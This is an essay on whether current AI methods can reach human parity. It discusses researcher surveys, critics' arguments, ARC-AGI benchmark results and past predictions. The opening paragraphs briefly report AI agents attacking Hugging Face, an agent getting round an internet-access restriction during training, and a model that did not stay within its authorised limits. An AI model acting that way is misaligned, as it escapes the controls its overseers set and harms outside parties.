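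In 2026 progress also faced a different obstacle, as developers chose to stop some of their own work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

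In another incident on 20 September, an agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

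None of this is evidence that scaling has failed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it was too weak. A two-week pause is also too short to show up in Epoch AI's index, which normally rises by about 0.6 points in that time. If every leading developer paused for six months, the index would be about eight points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the graph would look just like a technical plateau. To tell the difference, a reader would need to know whether developers had trained larger models and been disappointed, or hadn't trained them. The reader would also need to know what models developers hadn't released, since the one behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts doesn't appear in any public ranking.

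## Whether present methods lack an ability that scale cannot supply

Shortages of text, chips and money can delay human parity, but a dead end would prevent it. People who think current AI is heading for a dead end can still accept that it keeps improving. Suppose a job requires knowledge, reasoning and the ability to learn the job's peculiarities, and a model manages these with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 5%. If failing at any one of them spoils the work, the model succeeds about 4% of the time. More training that made its knowledge and reasoning perfect would raise its exam scores in both, but would raise its success at the job only to 5%.

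This argument requires only one ability that matters for people's work and that more training of the present kind won't produce. It can hold even if human thought is computable and learning it is tractable. Rising benchmark scores can't refute it, because scores should also rise if it is correct. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects published arguments of this kind and excludes any about inner features such as consciousness.

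### What AI researchers doubted in 2025

Many researchers think present methods lack an ability that scale cannot supply. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

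The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the questions on general intelligence were optional too, the 76% is a share of fewer than 475 people.

The survey question covered all current approaches and asked only about scaling them up, though Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the result as a verdict on large language models. Someone who expected success from larger models plus one new idea should have answered "unlikely". The panel behind the survey also worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained to reason at length were new, and it's unclear whether respondents counted that training as a current approach.

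The panel's report names things it considers missing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning (learning that lasts, after training has ended), a structured memory for events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Individual critics have argued in detail that several of these are missing.

### Learning from few examples

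The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, not skill itself. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games has not shown much intelligence.

Language models look bad by this standard. A child might hear about 100 million words while growing up. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words, which is over 10,000 times as many, and later models were trained on far more.

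The pseudonymous essayist Gwern rejects all the usual explanations in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Children take in a huge amount through their senses, but most of it is repetitive, and blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. Children can choose what to learn from, but many choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Researchers who copy proposed biological learning rules get results no better than the standard method gives, which would be odd if brains simply had a better design.

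Gwern also points out that networks do about as well as people in some narrow comparisons. For instance, they can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and in one experiment, a model learned to translate an obscure language from a grammar book. So the puzzle is why training needs so much text when the trained model can learn from so little.

Gwern's own answer is that today's models memorise too well. In an effect called grokking, a small network memorises the answers to a set of arithmetic problems and fails on new ones, but if training continues long enough, it sometimes finds a general method and starts to get the new ones right. Gwern proposes training a far larger model than today's, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters, on only about 100 million varied words, with large adjustments during training to keep it from settling on memorised solutions. He calls the idea speculative,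 and I know of nobody who has tried it at near that size. If it works, the missing ingredient would be a training method, and the network's design could stay much the same.

Inefficient learning matters for human parity mainly where examples are scarce. A model can learn contract law even if it needs thousands of lifetimes of reading to do so. But no amount of public text will teach it how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

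### Learning that lasts

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel answers that it would not be worthwhile to build a training system for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. He argues that people are valuable because they learn hundreds of such tasks as they go.

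Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a more basic criticism in an interview with Patel in September 2025. He thinks language models are a dead end because they learn what a person would say rather than what happens when the models act. His criticism is awkward for believers in scaling because they like to quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform others. Sutton still believes this, but he wants to scale a system that learns continually from its own experience.

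Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because a network that trains on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier and can also become worse at learning. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a standard network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. The researchers largely prevented the decline with a small change, continually resetting a few of the least useful units, though they tested it on networks much smaller than a language model.

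One reader of Patel's essay suggested that models may not need to change their weights to learn a job. If they become good enough at taking and using notes, they could learn it the way a forgetful but organised person does. Thousands of copies could also pool what they learn, which no group of employees can do nearly as well.

Patel expects gradual progress on continual learning. He predicted that in 2026 a laboratory would release something it called continual learning, and that matching people might take another five to ten years. If he is right, no single discovery will supply this ability.

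### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language leaves out most of what people know. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train the largest language models. From this the child learns, without needing written descriptions, that objects fall and that cups hold water.

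LeCun's alternative is to train a network on video to predict an abstract summary of the next moment rather than every pixel, since most of the pixel detail, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable. A robot can use such predictions to choose between possible actions. Meta, where he worked at the time, released a system of this kind called V-JEPA 2 in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of internet video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in rooms it had never seen, with success rates of 65% to 80%.

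The best evidence for LeCun's view is that robots still fail at most household tasks. Patel observes that this can't be mainly a hardware problem, because people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training.

Gwern disagrees with LeCun, arguing that counting raw bytes overstates how much can be learned from vision, since an image seems to hold only as much information as a few hundred or thousand tokens. He adds that training on robot data has so far not improved performance on other tasks, while models pretrained on text have helped robots considerably. Both could be right about different kinds of work, since a machine may need a lot of practice in the physical world to match a plumber but none to match a tax adviser.

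### Reliable reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, he described a vision system that identified an apple as an iPod because a paper label on it read "iPod", and another that mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough. He thinks such systems match surface patterns and so make mistakes on unusual cases.

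*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, seemed to strongly support the view that present methods lack an ability that scale cannot supply. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy collapsed to zero. They also began reasoning for less time as the puzzles approached that point, and giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

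In a reply he later described as partly a joke, Alex Lawsen pointed out real faults in the study. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, writing it out takes about 330,000 tokens, five times as many as the models were allowed. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers marked models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly.

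The token limit doesn't explain every failure, because models also failed on towers of around ten disks, whose 1,023 moves would have fit within it. But even a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right completes 1,023 in a row only 36% of the time, so failing at that length doesn't show that it lacks the procedure. Marcus replied that ordinary computers have solved this puzzle since 1957 without such errors. That's a fair complaint about language models working unaided, but a weak argument that scaling present methods won't be enough, because people also make mistakes on long repetitive tasks and use computers to avoid them.

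Marcus's broader suggestion of combining neural networks with symbolic methods has some independent support. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of a public set of abstract puzzles from Chollet's ARC-AGI-2. Combined with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

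### A barrier that writing removes

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process the whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with realistic arithmetic precision, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is.

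A transformer that answers in one pass probably cannot follow a shell game of arbitrary length. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps two cups at a time and asks where the ball is after *n* swaps. Theorists generally believe, though nobody has proved it, that no fixed number of computing stages is enough for every *n*. If they are right, any such transformer will fail once the sequence is long enough, and adding layers would only raise the length at which it fails.

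But the task becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, because each new pass then only has to apply one swap to the last position written. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can follow games like this one if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. They also proved that when the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

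As far as anyone knows, a transformer cannot follow a long shell game without writing anything down before it answers. Letting the same network write first removes this barrier, so a critic who pointed out the limitation in 2020 would have been wrong to call the design a dead end. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, which took developers several more years of work on reasoning. Nor does it show that other missing abilities will be as easy to add.

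### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure learning from few examples, and they have become the main test of whether present methods lack some ability. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a New York University study, people solved an average of 64% of the harder public puzzles.

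The early results on these puzzles are the best evidence anyone has produced that present methods lack an ability scale cannot supply, because larger models trained only to predict text never got far. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, while language models improved enormously at almost everything else. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that even the newest base models still did poorly in March 2026.

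Then in December 2024 o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had also trained it on many of the public puzzles, but such training had never brought earlier language models close to that score.

The puzzles in the second version, from March 2025, take people about five minutes each, up from half a minute in the first. Leading models' scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, compared with a human success rate of 62%. The 95.0% score is OpenAI's own figure, published with *GPT-6 Astra*.

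Some of this rise may come from practice. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt doesn't explain which colour each number stands for. Google's Gemini 3 still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning, as ARC puzzles do. The foundation concluded that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and suspects that developers have trained models, on purpose or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

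### Games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, is harder to practise for. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games used for official scoring are secret and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers had said that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory.

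If a typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, then

score for the level = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

so a machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. A cap then keeps the score for a whole game from exceeding 100%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept any game that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't show how well a typical person would do. Using the foundation's logs, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

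When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37%, under an earlier version of the scoring rule.) Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% that summer, about twenty times the previous OpenAI model's score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% less than two months later.

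OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores were caused by the foundation's harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the record got long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

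A similar arrangement produced Astra's score of 99.9%, also on the secret games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% this way even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

A harness can also inflate a model's score by containing a person's solution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game with a harness that researchers had written after studying some of the public games, and 0% on another game with the same harness. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% is legitimate by that standard, and people playing the games also remember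 what they were thinking a minute ago.

### What the scores refute

The results refute the claim that current kinds of networks can't work out unfamiliar abstract rules. They also refute the test designers' prediction that machines would need far more actions than people even after the machines could solve the games. In the setup that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

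Astra's success is consistent with the claim that scaling text prediction was not enough, because it came after developers had added reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and a way of keeping that reasoning between moves. To that extent the sceptics were right that something was missing, but they overestimated how much would have to change, since most of these additions work on top of the same kind of network.

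*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that machines struggle with the games mainly because of perception, not planning, since the games arrive as tables of integers. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could play one of the games in that format once it had the right strategy. If the paper is right, the early scores of under 1% understated how well the models could reason.

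In December 2026, specialised programs from four teams passed 85% on the second version of the test in the foundation's annual contest, and one of the teams, Tufa Labs, also won the separate games contest on the third version with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Programs in the games contest have nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. These results suggest that good ideas can replace a great deal of computing power on a known type of problem, but the programs can solve only that type.

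ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of life. They also test learning over minutes or hours, so they can't show whether a model would get better at a job over six months. Astra's best run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

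### Predictions of walls and of parity

AI systems soon passed several predicted limits. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained on text alone, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer questions about this by the end of the year. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He was right that confident errors would persist, but progress over the next four years was faster than almost anyone had expected.

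Sceptics have done better with narrower predictions. In March 2024 Marcus predicted that several more models would reach GPT-4's level that year, but that there would be no massive advance and no reliable way to stop models from making up facts. This was mostly right, although o3 appeared in December. Also in December, Chollet and his colleagues predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the second set of ARC puzzles, and the released version scored about 3%.

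Predictions of imminent parity have a longer record of failure. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

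Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was closer. He predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code. Alberto noted in July 2026 that if the trend continued, models would saturate ARC's games by the end of the year. They did so within about two months in the setup that keeps a model's reasoning, but not in the standard one.

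This sample is biased, because people remember bold predictions that failed. Still, sceptics have mostly been wrong about particular tasks they said machines couldn't do, while believers have mostly been wrong about when machines would do whole jobs. Patel similarly observes that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect, but useful only as fast as pessimists expect.

### A prediction that could settle it

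After each AI success, a sceptic can name another missing ability. Patel defends doing this up to a point. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of all office work. When it didn't, he reasonably concluded that office work takes more than he had thought. But a critic who can always add another requirement will never have to admit that present methods work.

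People who believe scaling is enough can also protect that view from counterexamples by counting every new idea as scaling. Mother Jones' *The Long, Hype-Strewn Road to General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes people who thought that DeepMind's model Gato and similar systems had already provided the blueprint for general intelligence. Nando de Freitas, who worked on Gato, wrote that it was now all about scale. His list of remaining work included smarter memory, innovative data and new kinds of input, and these categories could cover nearly any discovery.

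The organisers of ARC came closer than most to committing themselves on what the scores would mean. When the games came out, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that general intelligence had arrived, and it stood by both statements in September. But neither statement specifies which methods a developer may use, so the scores can't show whether scaling was enough.

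A useful prediction would specify the ability, the human reference, the permitted methods and the date. For continual learning, an employer could give a model and a group of recruits the same job, documents and feedback for six months, then compare how much each had improved on work that nobody had planned at the start. The model could keep notes, but its weights would stay fixed. A sceptic might predict that no such model will improve even half as much as the median recruit before 2030, however much computing power is used to train it. A believer in scaling would predict that larger models trained in the same way will match the median recruit by then. The sceptic was right if matching the recruit takes a new way of updating the weights, even if parity follows a month later. If notes and larger models are enough, the sceptic was wrong about continual learning and can't defend the prediction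 by switching to a different ability.
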